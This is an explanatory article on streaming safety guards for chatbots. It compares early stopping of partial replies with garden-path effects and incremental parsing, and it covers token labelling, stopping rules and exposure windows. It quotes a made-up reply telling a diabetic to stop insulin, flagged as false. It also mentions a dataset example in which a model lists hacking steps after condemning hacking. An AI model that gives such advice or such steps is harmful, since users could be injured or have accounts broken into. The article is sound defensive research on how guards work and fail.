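# Can a safety classifier judge a reply before its meaning is settled? Streaming moderation and garden-path effects

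## How streamed replies are checked while they are being written

Streaming moderation means checking a chatbot's reply for harmful content while the model is still producing it. Most chatbots display their replies word by word, and the companies that run them often use a second program, called a safety classifier or guard, to stop a reply that becomes dangerous, for instance by giving medical advice that could kill someone. During streaming, the guard has to judge an unfinished reply, and later words can change the meaning of earlier ones. For decades, linguists have studied the closely related problem of how readers and computer programs settle on an interpretation of a sentence before it ends.

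### One token at a time

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the text is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The software around the model picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. If it picks "all", then "the" has a probability of 0.77 of coming next. To write a reply, the software repeats these steps, often hundreds of times, until the model produces an end marker.

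The text produced so far is the prefix, and whatever follows it is a continuation. A guard cannot check the continuation ahead of time because the model has not generated it yet. The model samples each continuation, so the prefix "So long and thanks for" can lead to different sentences.

The loop takes time, so products show unfinished text. NVIDIA, a chipmaker that also supplies guard software, timed 20 requests to OpenAI's GPT-4o model. Its *Working with Streaming Output* reports that the first text arrived after an average of 0.55 seconds with streaming and 3.68 seconds without it. Waits in ordinary use vary much more. In *Worth the Wait?*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) studied compar:IA, a French government website where visitors put one question to two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better answer. For a set of frequently repeated questions, the median fresh answer took 4.3 seconds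 to finish, and the middle half took between 1.4 and 20.3 seconds.

Longer waits also make users less likely to continue a conversation. Visitors to compar:IA asked a second question in 22% of conversations, and each doubling of the wait in the first exchange lowered that share by about 1.3 percentage points. The site also stored some answers and sometimes replayed them almost instantly. The same text won 57% of its decisive votes when visitors watched it appear gradually and 29% when it appeared at once. Chen and colleagues did not test a pause followed by a block of text, which is what users see when a reply is held back, so the result does not carry over directly. But it suggests that users value watching the text appear as well as having it start early.

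### Checking the end, or checking every prefix

A guard takes in the user's prompt and the model's text and returns a score, usually between 0 and 1, for how likely the text is to be harmful. If the score is at or above a threshold the operator chooses, the guard judges the text harmful. A full-response guard does this once, on the finished reply, while a streaming guard does it for every prefix. Other systems check at intervals between these extremes. NVIDIA's software checks the text in chunks of 200 tokens by default. *SentGuard* (2026) treats a check after every token and a single check at the end as the two extremes of one schedule, and places its own checks at the ends of sentences.

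Both kinds are in use. OpenAI's API can return moderation scores with a reply, but the company's *Streaming API responses* tells developers that the scores arrive only after the full output, and warns that partial completions "may be more difficult to evaluate". Anthropic runs streaming classifiers on its Claude models. Its *Handle streaming refusals* explains that when a classifier intervenes, the reply ends midway with the stop reason "refusal", and the message sent to the developer can still contain the text generated before that point.

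A made-up exchange shows the drawbacks of each arrangement. A user with type 1 diabetes, a condition in which the body makes little or no insulin, asks whether she needs her injections on days when she feels fine. The model replies: "Many people ask this. Stop taking your insulin once you feel well. Your body has learned to manage without it." The advice is false and could kill her. In this example, the model produces five words a second, so the twenty-word reply takes four seconds, and the guard's computation takes no time.

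The onset, the point at which the text first becomes harmful, is the fifth word, "Stop". A full-response guard reaches its verdict after four seconds, and the operator must decide what the user sees until then. If the screen stays blank, she reads nothing harmful, but every user with a harmless reply waits just as long. If the words appear as the model produces them, she reads all sixteen harmful words before the guard scores anything, and the operator can only remove them afterwards. *From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) describes the same choice between leaking harmful text and delaying the service. *Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026) calls the time during which unsafe text is on display an "exposure window".

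If a streaming guard is used instead, its score stays low through the first sentence, rises during the second and crosses the threshold at "well", the twelfth word. The model never generates its last eight words, but eight harmful words have already reached the user. Exposure is the harmful text that reaches the user before the guard acts.

| Arrangement | First word appears after | Harmful words shown |
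|---|---|---|
| Full-response guard, text hidden until the verdict | 4.0 seconds | 0 |
| Full-response guard, text shown as the model produces it | 0.2 seconds | 16 |
| Streaming guard that fires at the twelfth word | 0.2 seconds | 8 |

Vendors are open about the middle and bottom rows. OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking*, a page for developers who use its guard toolkit, recommends streaming for low-risk applications and notes that violating content may briefly appear before a guard triggers. OpenAI advises developers who request moderation scores with a reply to review the results before showing the text to anyone, which is the approach in the top row.

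A lower threshold would improve the result in the bottom row. If the guard fired at "insulin", the eighth word, exposure would fall to four words. The drawback of firing early appears only when the reply ends differently.

### Up the garden path

A garden-path effect occurs when a reader, or a model, settles on an interpretation of a prefix that later words show to be wrong. The psycholinguist Thomas Bever made "The horse raced past the barn fell" a famous example in 1970. The sentence is grammatical, though few people think so at first. Readers take "raced" as the main verb, so they can't fit "fell" into the sentence when they reach it. They have to go back and read "raced past the barn" as a description of the horse, as in "the horse that somebody raced past the barn", which makes "fell" the main verb.

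Chatbot replies can do the same thing without odd grammar. The diabetic user's question could instead get this answer: "Many people ask this. Stop taking your insulin once you feel well, some videos say. They are wrong: you need it every day." The alarming instruction turns out to be a claim from videos, and the next sentence corrects it. This reply is safe, and it is the more useful of the two because it names bad advice the user may have seen.

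The two replies answer the same question and are identical up to the word "well". A guard computes its score from the prompt and the part of the reply written so far, so at the twelfth word it must give both replies the same score. If it stops the first reply there, it also stops the second. Better training cannot help the guard tell them apart at that point, because they differ only in what comes after "well".

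A person who stumbles over "fell" can reread the sentence, but a guard that ends the reply at "well" stops the model from writing the words that would have corrected the reading. If the fragment stays on the screen, the result is worse than a lost answer, because the user sees "Stop taking your insulin once you feel well" without the warning that was about to follow.

A stop is premature if the prefix written so far is not harmful. If the guard had fired at "Stop taking", the stop would have been premature in both replies because those two words are harmless, but it would have been a mistake about the finished reply only in the second. Firing at "well" is harder to classify because the second reply is clearly safe as a whole, but its first twelve words, read alone, are dangerous advice. Whether a guard was wrong to stop there depends on whether it is supposed to judge the fragment or the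 whole reply.

### Counting the mistakes

Most published results judge the reply. Suppose a guard checks 100 replies, of which 20 are harmful and 80 are safe. With the threshold at 0.5 it flags 24: 16 of the harmful ones and 8 of the safe ones. The 8 safe replies are false positives, and the 4 harmful replies that it missed are false negatives. Recall is the share of harmful replies that the guard catches, here 16 of 20, or 0.80. Precision is the share of its flags that are right, 16 of 24, or 0.67. F1 combines the two into one number, their harmonic mean:

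F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.73

With the threshold raised to 0.9, the guard might flag only 14 replies, 12 harmful and 2 safe. Precision rises to 0.86, recall drops to 0.60, and F1 is 0.71. The two settings have almost the same F1 but affect the chatbot's users very differently, since the lower threshold cuts off four times as many safe replies and the higher one misses twice as many harmful ones.

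*HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) reports a precision of 84.1% and a recall of 80.5% for its streaming guard over 12,347 test replies. Roughly one flag in six falls on a safe reply, and about one harmful reply in five is missed. Nearly half of the test replies are harmful, but the share in everyday traffic is far smaller, so at the same error rates a much larger part of the flags would fall on safe replies. However, many of the safe test replies deal with sensitive subjects on purpose, and ordinary conversation should set off fewer false alarms.

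A guard that scores every prefix has many more chances to make a mistake, which these measures do not show. Lenin and colleagues use a latched verdict: once the rule for stopping fires, the reply counts as harmful whatever the later text says. If that rule is a single threshold, one stray high score anywhere in the reply is enough to trigger it. If each token of a harmless 300-token reply carried an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of a false alarm, about 26% of such replies would be stopped. Scores of neighbouring tokens tend to move together, so the true figure would be lower, but long replies would still be more prone to false alarms than short ones. To require more evidence before a stop, Li and colleagues let the operator set how many tokens must score as harmful before the reply ends. A higher number reduces false alarms, but the guard then misses more harm and stops harmful replies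 later.

F1 also doesn't measure timing. A guard gets the same credit for flagging a harmful reply at its first word, at the onset of the harm, or at its last word. A guard that flags the first word, before the reply contains any harm, may just be reacting to the user's question.

### What a stop removes

During streaming, the guard has the prompt and the part of the reply written so far, which the model could continue in many ways. Lenin and colleagues give the example "To synthesise this compound, you would first need", which may lead to a refusal, a textbook overview or a detailed procedure. The guard can let the next token through or stop the reply, and stopping it rules out all of these continuations.

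If 30 of every 100 continuations of a prefix would end in harm, stopping all 100 there prevents 30 harmful replies but also cuts off 70 safe ones. If the replies continue instead, the guard can still stop the harmful ones later, when their text makes the harm clear, but users will read some harmful text in the meantime. How much they read depends on how quickly the harm unfolds. A long procedure may be useless without its later steps, while a single sentence about insulin can do its damage in two seconds. So the question is at which prefix a guard has enough evidence to stop a reply that a later word might still have made safe.

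Long before chatbots, computational linguists used on-line semantic filtering in programs that analyse sentences. It rejects an analysis of a fragment before the sentence ends if the partial interpretation is implausible or anomalous. Guards such as HaloGuard 2.0 are trained to detect the point at which harmful text has appeared, so that the reply can be stopped there. Kavumba and colleagues propose stopping sooner, when the likely continuations are harmful even though the prefix is not. The remaining option is to delay the display so that the guard can read ahead of the user. *SentGuard* releases only sentences that it has already checked, and Amazon's Bedrock service also delays the display by default, according to AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*.

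## The linguists' case for rejecting a sentence fragment early

On-line semantic filtering began as a way to save computing time. A parser is a program that works out the grammatical structure of a sentence, and a long sentence usually has far more possible structures than readers notice. Milward and Cooper (1994), in *Incremental Interpretation*, give an extreme example from the linguist Edward Stabler. In a 35-word sentence, the speaker describes putting a bouquet in a vase on a chest of drawers and mentions the occasion for which each was given as a present. The sentence has 4,862 parses, or complete grammatical analyses, which differ only in what each phrase attaches to. For example, "for my birthday" could give the occasion for the vase or, absurdly, the speaker's reason for moving the flowers.

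### How the readings multiply

The number of parses grows so fast because each new phrase adds another place where the next one can attach. "The burglar blew open the safe with the dynamite" has two parses, since either the burglar used the dynamite or the safe had dynamite in it. Suppose the sentence continues with "in the cellar". If the burglar used the dynamite, the new phrase can describe the blast or the dynamite. If the dynamite was in the safe, it can describe the blast, the safe or the dynamite, which brings the total to five parses. A third phrase raises it to 14, and with eight phrases this way of counting gives 4,862.

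Suppose the parser rejects the reading in which the safe is full of dynamite as soon as it reaches the word "dynamite", with seven phrases still to come. It then never has to build 3,432 of the 4,862 parses. If it waits until the end, it has to build all of them and then work out which are absurd. Milward and Cooper describe this gain from discarding an implausible analysis of a fragment before it multiplies.

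Rules about grammatical structure can eliminate some parses without reference to meaning. The psycholinguist Lyn Frazier proposed one such rule, minimal attachment, in which readers first choose the analysis with the fewest branching points. But the rule selects the same structure for "blew up the safe with the dynamite" and "blew up the safe with the diamonds". To parse both correctly, a reader has to know that burglars use dynamite to blow up safes and find diamonds inside them.

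### Using the scene to choose a reading

Several researchers in the 1980s worked on ways to use that kind of knowledge before the sentence ends. Chris Mellish treated interpretation as narrowing down candidates, and Haddock (1987), in *Incremental Interpretation and Combinatory Categorial Grammar*, applied the idea to phrases that pick out a particular object. Haddock's example was "the rabbit in the hat", which listeners understand even when they can see two hats, as long as only one has a rabbit in it. After "the rabbit", the candidates are all the rabbits in view. The word "in" leaves only rabbits that are in something, and "the hat" leaves only the one in a hat.

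Stephen Crain and Mark Steedman argued that context settles many ambiguities in a similar way, because people favour the reading in which a phrase identifies exactly one thing. Altmann (1985) tested this in *The Resolution of Local Syntactic Ambiguity by the Human Sentence Processing Mechanism* with a story about a burglar who finds two safes, one holding diamonds and the other emeralds. "The safe" could refer to either, so readers need "with the diamonds" to know which one the burglar blew open. They read this sentence faster than the one containing "with the dynamite", the opposite of what minimal attachment predicts.

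Altmann and Steedman (1988), in *Interaction with context during human sentence processing*, turned this into a general proposal. If people interpret a sentence more or less word by word, they can use each partial interpretation to choose between grammatical analyses as they read. Steedman and Altmann (1989), in *Ambiguity in context*, a reply to critics of the proposal, defended the view that readers can resolve such ambiguities as soon as they meet them, in a single left-to-right pass.

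*A Computational Model of Syntactic Processing* (Niv, 1993) models the same idea with two components. The first builds every grammatical analysis of the words so far, without ranking them. The second interprets those analyses and sometimes discards one, but only when a competing analysis suits the conversation better.

### Five steps for every word

A fragment such as "Mary introduced" is neither true nor false, which makes it hard to call plausible or implausible. Semanticists write its meaning as a function with gaps in it:

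λx.λy.intr(mary, x, y)

The Greek letter lambda marks a placeholder. In *Grammars and Processors*, Steedman (1992) explains that a lambda expression for "Mary prefers" stands for the property of being a thing that Mary prefers. "Mary introduced" has two placeholders for later words to fill, one for the person she introduced and one for the person she introduced them to.

An expression like this involves no guess about how the sentence will end. "Mary thinks John" could continue with any number of grammatical structures, but in a simple grammar two lambda expressions cover them all. One covers endings such as "sleeps", however deeply embedded, and the other allows for a word like "probably" that modifies the whole sentence.

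The parser makes the guess when it has to judge plausibility. Milward and Cooper follow an argument by Nick Chater, Martin Pickering and Milward, in *What is Incremental Interpretation?* (1994), that the parser should first turn the fragment into a proposition by putting "something" in every gap, which logicians call existential closure. "Mary introduced" becomes "Mary introduced something to something", which is true or false and can therefore be plausible or implausible.

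| Words so far | Lambda expression | Proposition to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Mary introduced | λx.λy.intr(mary, x, y) | Mary introduced something to something |
| Mary introduced John | λy.intr(mary, john, y) | Mary introduced John to something |
| Mary introduced John to | λy.intr(mary, john, y) | Mary introduced John to something |
| Mary introduced John to Sue | intr(mary, john, sue) | Mary introduced John to Sue |

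The procedure that Milward and Cooper sketch, which they call a rough algorithm, has five steps:

1. Read the next word.
2. Combine its meaning with the lambda expression built so far.
3. Fill the remaining gaps with "something" to get a proposition.
4. Assert the new proposition. If it does not entail the previous one, retract the previous one and every conclusion drawn from it.
5. Judge whether the new proposition is plausible. If it is not, block this analysis.

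One proposition entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Each proposition in the table entails the one above it. For example, if Mary introduced John to something, she introduced something to something. The parser adds detail with each word and never has to remove any.

With "Mary introduced no one to anybody", by contrast, the parser makes a false assertion early and retracts it by the end of the sentence. After two words it has asserted that Mary introduced something to something, and it may have inferred that two people have now met. When it reads "no one", it forms the new proposition that Mary introduced no one to anything. This does not entail the old proposition, so step 4 retracts the old one along with the inference about the meeting. To find every conclusion that must be retracted, Milward and Cooper suggest storing each one with a list of the sources it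 depends on, and retracting it if any of those sources is retracted.

### Endings that contradict each other

Milward and Cooper show that a parser cannot avoid retractions by asserting something weaker at the start. If it reads "Mary introduced" and asserts only that Mary introduced someone to somebody, it might still have to retract that, because the full sentence could be the negation, "Mary introduced no one to anybody".

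If the parser is never to retract a proposition q, q must follow from the finished sentence however it ends, so it must follow from both p and not-p. One of these is always true, so q is always true too. Milward and Cooper write that the only proposition compatible with both is "the trivial proposition". It contains no information about Mary and can't be implausible, so a filter that relied on it would never reject anything.

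Step 3 therefore assumes that no later word will cancel the "something". That is probably right in most cases, since people who say "Mary introduced" usually go on to report an introduction. The argument, which Chater, Pickering and Milward discuss at greater length, establishes that the parser must make such an assumption to reject anything before the end of the sentence, but not how often the assumption is wrong.

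Narrowing down candidates has the same weakness. Milward and Cooper's example is "the rabbit in none of the boxes". If there are two rabbits, one in a box and one on the grass, the program drops the rabbit on the grass at "in" because it isn't in anything. At "none of the boxes", it drops the other one. No candidates remain, although the phrase correctly describes the rabbit on the grass.

A whole clause can mislead a program in this way too. The first two words of "John left if Mary left" could be a complete sentence. If the program permanently deletes every situation in which John stayed after reading them, it cannot restore those situations when it reaches "if", even though the full sentence allows for the possibility that neither of them left.

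Milward and Cooper avoid this by building the logical form word by word but evaluating each new version from scratch, so deletions made at an earlier word do not carry over. A streaming guard also scores each prefix from scratch, so its score can rise at "Stop taking your insulin" and fall again at "some videos say", but the lower score does not reverse a verdict that has already been latched.

Listeners may have to revise their reading of a sentence even after it is grammatically complete. Milward and Cooper borrow an example from the logician Jon Barwise, in which a reporter announces that "every 11 seconds a man is mugged" in New York. Listeners naturally take this to mean a different man each time. The reporter then says that they are here to interview him, which reveals that the same man is mugged every 11 seconds. Barwise called such cases jungle paths.

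### A true sentence that the filter rejects

The parser could recover from "Mary introduced no one to anybody" because the sentence's early proposition was false but plausible. The made-up sentence "The baby drove nobody to the airport" illustrates the case where the early proposition is implausible.

After "The baby drove", existential closure gives "The baby drove something to something". Babies can't drive, so step 5 blocks the analysis. The next word, "nobody", would have produced a new proposition that is true of practically every baby. Since the new proposition does not entail the old one, step 4 would have retracted the old one. But the parser has already abandoned the analysis, so it rejects a true sentence.

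Another sense of "drove" might pass the test, as in "The baby drove her parents mad". The parser can continue with that sense for a few words, but it does not fit "to the airport", and the parser has already discarded the sense that does.

The algorithm can withdraw an assertion at any later word, but it has no step for lifting a block, so a block is permanent. A year later, Milward (1995) outlined two less strict designs in *Incremental Interpretation of Categorial Grammar*. In one, the parser follows the highest-ranked analysis and backtracks if its plausibility drops too low. It could therefore return to the reading in which the baby is driving after the other sense of "drove" had failed at "airport". In the other, the parser keeps a fixed number of the best analyses in parallel, so it would retain that reading unless too many others ranked higher. Niv's interpreter would also keep a reading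 that has no rival, because it discards an analysis only when a competitor is more suitable.

These designs give up some of the savings, because each analysis the parser keeps in reserve takes up memory and may still have to be extended. If the parser never discarded anything, it would have to build all 4,862 parses. A designer therefore has to decide how much computing time to use to protect against unusual sentences.

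### Milward and Cooper's doubts

Milward and Cooper were themselves unsure whether filtering was worth the effort for complete sentences. A program that alternates between grammar and meaning spends time interpreting fragments that the grammar would have ruled out a few words later. By 1994, programmers could also store thousands of parses in one compact structure, recording shared parts only once, so there was less to gain from discarding parses early.

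They also thought that judging plausibility was very hard for a computer, except in narrow domains. Simple statistics could often replace that judgment. For example, a program can interpret "the rich bank" without understanding money or rivers. It counts how often "rich" occurs with each sense of "bank", financial or riverside, in text where the senses are already marked.

Counts of which words tend to occur together fail when the meaning depends on the situation. Milward and Cooper's example is "The decorators painted a wall with cracks". If the room was supposed to look run-down, the decorators painted the cracks on. If the clients could not afford wallpaper, the wall was already cracked and the decorators painted over it. The words are identical in both cases, so the counts can't distinguish them. This objection applies less to modern language models, which take into account surrounding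 text such as the sentence about the wallpaper, and many guards are language models with further training.

Milward and Cooper found filtering more plausible in real-time interactive programs, such as a spell checker that works while the user types. With a complete sentence, a designer can filter either during the sentence or at the end. In an interactive program, they argue, the choice is whether to filter by meaning at all, since a warning is of little use once the writer has moved on.

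They were more confident about two other uses of early interpretation. One was a kitchen design program that could highlight the objects a user might be referring to, word by word, so that the user would know when the description was specific enough. The other was interrupting the user to save time. In their example, a user begins "Put the punch onto" and the computer breaks in to explain that the punch is bolted to the floor.

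The interruption could also be a mistake. The user may have been about to say "Put the punch onto the list of machines to unbolt", which is a sensible request. A mistaken interruption does little harm here because the user can explain and finish the command, losing only a few seconds.

Moderation resembles these settings in its time pressure, but it differs from spell checking, where the writer can go back and repair a bad sentence. *Minimal Change and Bounded Incremental Parsing* distinguishes programs that must handle changes anywhere in a text from programs that only receive new material at the end. A model that streams its reply normally cannot revise what it has already sent, so it can correct the impression left by a misleading opening sentence only by writing more.

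### What a guard throws away

When a parser's filter rejects one reading of a sentence, the words and the other readings remain. If it rejects the reading in which the safe is full of dynamite, the one in which the burglar has the dynamite is still available, and the speaker finishes the sentence either way. A guard discards the text itself, and every reading with it, as when it cuts off the reply about insulin at "well".

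Wrong rejections are therefore much easier to notice in parsing. If a parser has kept the wrong reading, a later word often fails to fit, as "fell" does in the sentence about the horse, prompting the parser to go back. When a classifier stops a reply too early, no later words arrive to reveal the mistake. The operator's log contains a fragment of alarming medical advice, so the stop looks correct. To find out whether the reply would have been safe, the operator has to let the model finish it out of the user's sight, preferably several times, since it may end differently each time.

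The standard for rejection also differs. Niv's interpreter compares analyses of the same words and drops the less suitable ones, whereas a guard only checks its score against the threshold and has no better version of the reply to replace the one it stops.

Acting early matters much more for a guard than for a parser. A parser that waits for the end of the sentence loses some computing time, and Milward and Cooper could reasonably conclude that the savings weren't worth the trouble. If a guard waits while the text is on display, users may read harmful content in the meantime, and efficient storage can't prevent that.

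The argument from contradictory endings does carry over to a guard that is supposed to judge the finished reply. If a prefix can lead to both a safe reply and a harmful one, the guard can't yet know which it will be. It can only predict what the model will write next, and some of those predictions will be wrong. The argument doesn't apply to a verdict on the fragment alone, or to cases where the fragment has already done harm that no ending can undo.

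Plausibility, however, is a poor guide to harm. A parser's filter would pass "Stop taking your insulin once you feel well", because the sentence is grammatical and easy to understand, yet it blocks the harmless "The baby drove". A filter with medical knowledge might flag the insulin reply when it goes on to claim, falsely, that the user's body has learned to manage without insulin. But accurate instructions for making a poison contain no false statement. A guard has to learn to recognise harm from examples labelled by people or other models, and if it is to stop a reply at the right word, those labels have to mark where the harm begins.

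## Stopping when harmful text has appeared

A guard trained for boundary detection looks for the earliest prefix that is already harmful, and the software ends the reply there. The argument from contradictory endings does not apply here, because once a reply contains a working recipe for a poison, no later text can remove it.

### Harm that later text leaves in place

Stopping a reply can't undo what users have already read, and *NExT-Guard* (2026), a paper on a streaming guard, argues that even a single unsafe token can expose harmful information.

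Later text often fails to remove the harm in earlier text. Li and colleagues built a dataset called FineHarm to train their guard, the Streaming Content Monitor. In one of its examples, a user asks for help with four tasks, including breaking into someone's email. The model sorts some numbers and writes a poem about the ocean. It then condemns hacking but lists six steps for doing it. The steps remain just as usable after the model adds a note telling the user not to follow them and ends with a recipe for an omelette.

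Lenin and colleagues also disregard opening disclaimers. They count a reply as unsafe if it starts with a refusal but then gives the procedure, and they place the onset of the harmful text where the procedure begins.

Stopping when harmful text has appeared assumes that harm is monotone, meaning that if a prefix is harmful, so is every longer version of it, including the finished reply. If that were always true, a guard that correctly identified the first harmful prefix would never stop a reply that was going to end safely. It would also never need to retract a verdict, whereas Milward and Cooper's parser must do so when it reaches "no one". In *Kelp*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) adopt the assumption as a policy for their streaming guard, arguing that once a prefix is unsafe, later tokens should not switch the verdict back to safe.

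The assumption fits the hacking steps much better than it fits the insulin advice, where "some videos say" changes what the user has been told. Even where the assumption holds, someone has to label the harmful prefixes for the guard.

### Marking the harmful words

Most safety datasets give each reply a single label, which, as *ADTGuard* (2026) notes, does not specify where the harmful content begins. Applying that label to every token in a harmful reply trains the guard to flag even "Many people ask this" as dangerous. Applying it only to the last token trains the guard to be correct by the end of the reply, which *Kelp* warns will make it trigger late.

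Li and colleagues labelled tokens using a rule based on parts of speech. They started with 43,628 replies, each labelled harmful or safe, and had a language model split them into sentences and mark the harmful sentences. A second program then identified each word's part of speech. In harmful sentences, content words such as nouns, verbs and adjectives were labelled harmful, and the other words benign. In the insulin reply, this rule would label "Stop", "taking" and "insulin" harmful, along with "body" and "learned" in the next sentence, but would label "your" benign throughout.

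They had tried two other methods first. One compared a safety-trained model with an uncensored version of it and marked the words to which the two gave very different probabilities. The other asked a strong model to make the reply harmless by deleting as few words as possible. Neither produced reasonable labels when the researchers checked them by hand. A guard trained on the grammatical labels reached a macro F1 (the average of the F1 for harmful replies and the F1 for safe ones) of 97.9 out of 100, compared with 92.8 for the deletion labels and 89.9 for the probability labels. But these scores measure verdicts on whole replies, so they don't show that the rule marked the right words.

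The filtering of safe replies matters more for garden-path effects. Li and colleagues kept a safe reply only if the model had marked all of its sentences as benign. The number of safe replies fell from 29,564 to 16,245 during the process, and the finished dataset has about 29,000 replies in all. The model had instructions to mark "sensitive" sentences as well as harmful ones, which may explain why so many dropped out. A reply that quotes bad advice and then rejects it would survive only if the model took the rejection into account when it labelled the quotation. The guard therefore trains on few safe replies that contain an alarming sentence.

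The training also builds in the assumption that "harmful tokens only exist in harmful responses". While the guard is learning, a second scorer judges the whole reply from its last token. Let *c* be that score and *m* the highest score of any single token. The training pushes up the quantity

1 − *c* + *c* × *m*

which is low only when the whole reply looks harmful but no token does. If *c* is 0.9 and *m* is 0.2, it comes to 0.28, and raising *m* to 0.95 brings it to 0.96. Without this term, the macro F1 of the 1.5-billion-parameter guard fell from 97.9 to 92.5. The second scorer is not part of the finished guard, which has to work on unfinished text.

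The *SingProbe Technical Report* (Sing Team, 2026), from the Chinese company Ant Group, criticises FineHarm. The team inspected the word labels by hand and reports substantial noise. Its deeper objection is that harm is compositional, meaning that it comes from how words combine in context, so a single word, such as "body" in the insulin reply, often has no stable label of its own.

The team gives no error rate and was introducing its own benchmark, so it is hard to judge how much weight the criticism deserves. But Li and colleagues concede that parts of speech may miss some of what makes a reply harmful. Some of the noise may also matter little in practice, because the guard scores each word using all the text before it. It can learn that "body" is a sign of harm after "Stop taking your insulin" and harmless elsewhere.

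For its benchmark, the Sing Team labelled growing prefixes instead of words. A judge model assessed the first sentence, then the first two together, and so on until it classified the text so far as unsafe.

### Finding the boundary by sampling continuations

Qwen3Guard is a family of guards from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3Guard-Gen judges finished replies and Qwen3Guard-Stream judges every token. Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, describe how they turned whole-reply labels into token labels for the streaming version:

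1. Cut a harmful reply after each token, and have several language models write continuations of each prefix.
2. Have Qwen3Guard-Gen judge every completed reply. The prefix fails this test if at least 85% of them are unsafe or "controversial", the label for borderline content.
3. Have a large language model judge the prefix alone, with instructions not to predict what comes next.
4. Take the first prefix that fails both tests as the boundary. Its last token and all later tokens get the label of the original reply.

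They chose 85% because it agreed well with human judgements in pilot experiments. Step 3 uses a judge because the sampled continuations can exaggerate the risk. Some models readily write harmful text after a harmless opening, and the opening should not be judged harmful for that reason.

The following made-up figures show how the two tests could work on the insulin reply, with 20 continuations for each prefix.

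| Prefix ends at | Harmful continuations | Judge's verdict on the prefix alone | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| "this." | 3 of 20 | safe | safe |
| "taking" | 18 of 20 | safe | safe |
| "insulin" | 15 of 20 | unsafe | safe |
| "well" | 18 of 20 | unsafe | unsafe |

When the prefix ends at "taking", the continuations look harmful but the text so far is harmless. When it ends at "insulin", the judge flags the text, but a quarter of the continuations are harmless, such as "Stop taking your insulin and you could be in hospital within days". Only the prefix ending at "well" fails both tests.

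The third row shows that these labels already depend on sampled continuations, because the judge rates the prefix harmful but it is labelled safe when too many of its continuations are safe. A guard trained on these labels learns to flag prefixes that are already harmful and likely to stay harmful, although it never sees a continuation at run time. The labels also depend on which models wrote the continuations. More careful models would produce more safe endings, so the harmful label would start later in the reply. A guard trained directly on the share of harmful continuations, without the 85% cut-off or the judge, would be forecasting harm.

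With 20 continuations per prefix, the method would require generating and judging 6,000 completed replies for a single 300-token reply. The Sing Team gives this amount of computation as a reason for training its own guard from whole-reply labels.

### Building replies with a known onset

Lenin and colleagues mark the exact character where the harmful text begins. For the first 478,532 replies they used to train HaloGuard 2.0, they had a judge model quote the earliest passage that makes the reply unsafe and then searched for the quotation in the text. They excluded replies on which two judges disagreed.

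The labels were usable, but only 3,122 of the 144,721 harmful replies (2.2%) had any safe text before the harm, so the guard had few examples from which to learn where harm begins. It largely relied on the user's question instead, which was enough to do well in training.

For a second set of 106,043 replies, the researchers generated the safe opening and the harmful continuation separately, so they know exactly where the harmful text begins. About half of the harmful replies in this set begin with safe text, such as a caveat or a restatement of the question. Each safe reply also has a harmful twin that answers the same prompt in similar words. The twins turned out to be necessary. When the researchers had earlier relabelled 19,033 borderline replies as safe without adding harmful counterparts, the false-positive rate halved, but recall fell by 17 points because the guard had begun to classify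 whole topics as safe.

Tokens before the onset get a safe label, and all later tokens get an unsafe label. In this second phase, errors within 16 tokens of the onset count three times as much as errors elsewhere, which trains the guard to locate the onset accurately.

Even with an exact join, the first few words after it are still ambiguous. If the harmful piece is "Stop taking your insulin once you feel well", the label changes at "Stop", although "Stop" could just as easily begin a warning. Lenin and colleagues allow no tolerance and train the guard to treat the first token of the passage as unsafe. A guard can do this reliably only by guessing how the passage will continue. So the labels for both HaloGuard 2.0 and Qwen3Guard-Stream require some prediction, though for HaloGuard it covers only a few words.

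### From scores to a stop

The operator still needs a rule for turning the scores into a decision. The simplest is to stop at the first token the guard flags as unsafe. *FreoStream* (2026) defines this rule formally and warns that streaming guards often block sensitive but harmless text.

Li and colleagues instead count harmful tokens and stop the reply when the count reaches *k*, a rule they call Delay-*k*. The tokens need not be consecutive, which suits their labels because these switch between harmful and benign within a sentence. As *k* rose from 1 to 10, precision increased from about 0.84 to 0.98 and recall fell from about 0.99 to 0.91. They chose *k* = 4 for all three sizes of their guard model.

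The count never goes down, so false flags accumulate in a long reply. Suppose each token of a harmless reply has an independent 0.1% chance of a false flag. The chance of at least four flags is about 0.2% over 500 tokens, but 73% over 5,000. A running total that can also fall avoids this. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) uses such a total, known as CUSUM, to detect invented facts rather than harmful text. At the same rate of false alarms, CUSUM caught the onset in less than half as many tokens as a simple per-token detector.

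Qwen3Guard-Stream requires two flags in a row before it stops a reply, so earlier isolated flags do not add up. Zhao and colleagues call this method debouncing, a word engineers use for circuits that ignore the flicker when someone presses a switch.

Lenin and colleagues combine a strict test on one token with a looser test on two. If *p*ₜ is the score at token *t*, HaloGuard 2.0 stops at the first token where

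*p*ₜ ≥ 0.975, or both *p*ₜ₋₁ ≥ 0.70 and *p*ₜ ≥ 0.70

The first part is for short replies that comply at once, and the second is for replies that gradually become harmful without any single alarming word. Only rules that could fire on a harmful reply of one to three tokens were considered. Rules that need a long run of high scores did well on the benchmarks, where most harmful replies are long, but they can never catch a very short one. Such replies are so rare in the tests that missing them barely lowers F1. The multilingual version of HaloGuard nevertheless uses a rule of this kind. It needs three high scores in a row, so it can't flag an answer of one or two tokens.

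Suppose a guard gives the second sentence of the insulin reply these scores:

| Stop | taking | your | insulin | once | you | feel | well |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.86 |

The rules then stop the reply at four different words:

| Rule | Stops at | Harmful words shown |
|---|---|---|
| One score of at least 0.5 | insulin | 4 |
| Two in a row of at least 0.5 | once | 5 |
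| One of at least 0.975, or two in a row of at least 0.70 | feel | 7 |
| Four in total of at least 0.6 | well | 8 |

All four would also stop the safe reply, which is identical up to "well". A count of six would let the guard continue past that word. In the safe reply, the scores could fall at "some videos say" before the count reached six. In the harmful one, they would probably stay high through "Your body", and the guard would stop there after ten harmful words. The operator would avoid stopping the safe reply, but the user would see two more words of the harmful one.

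### One error is enough

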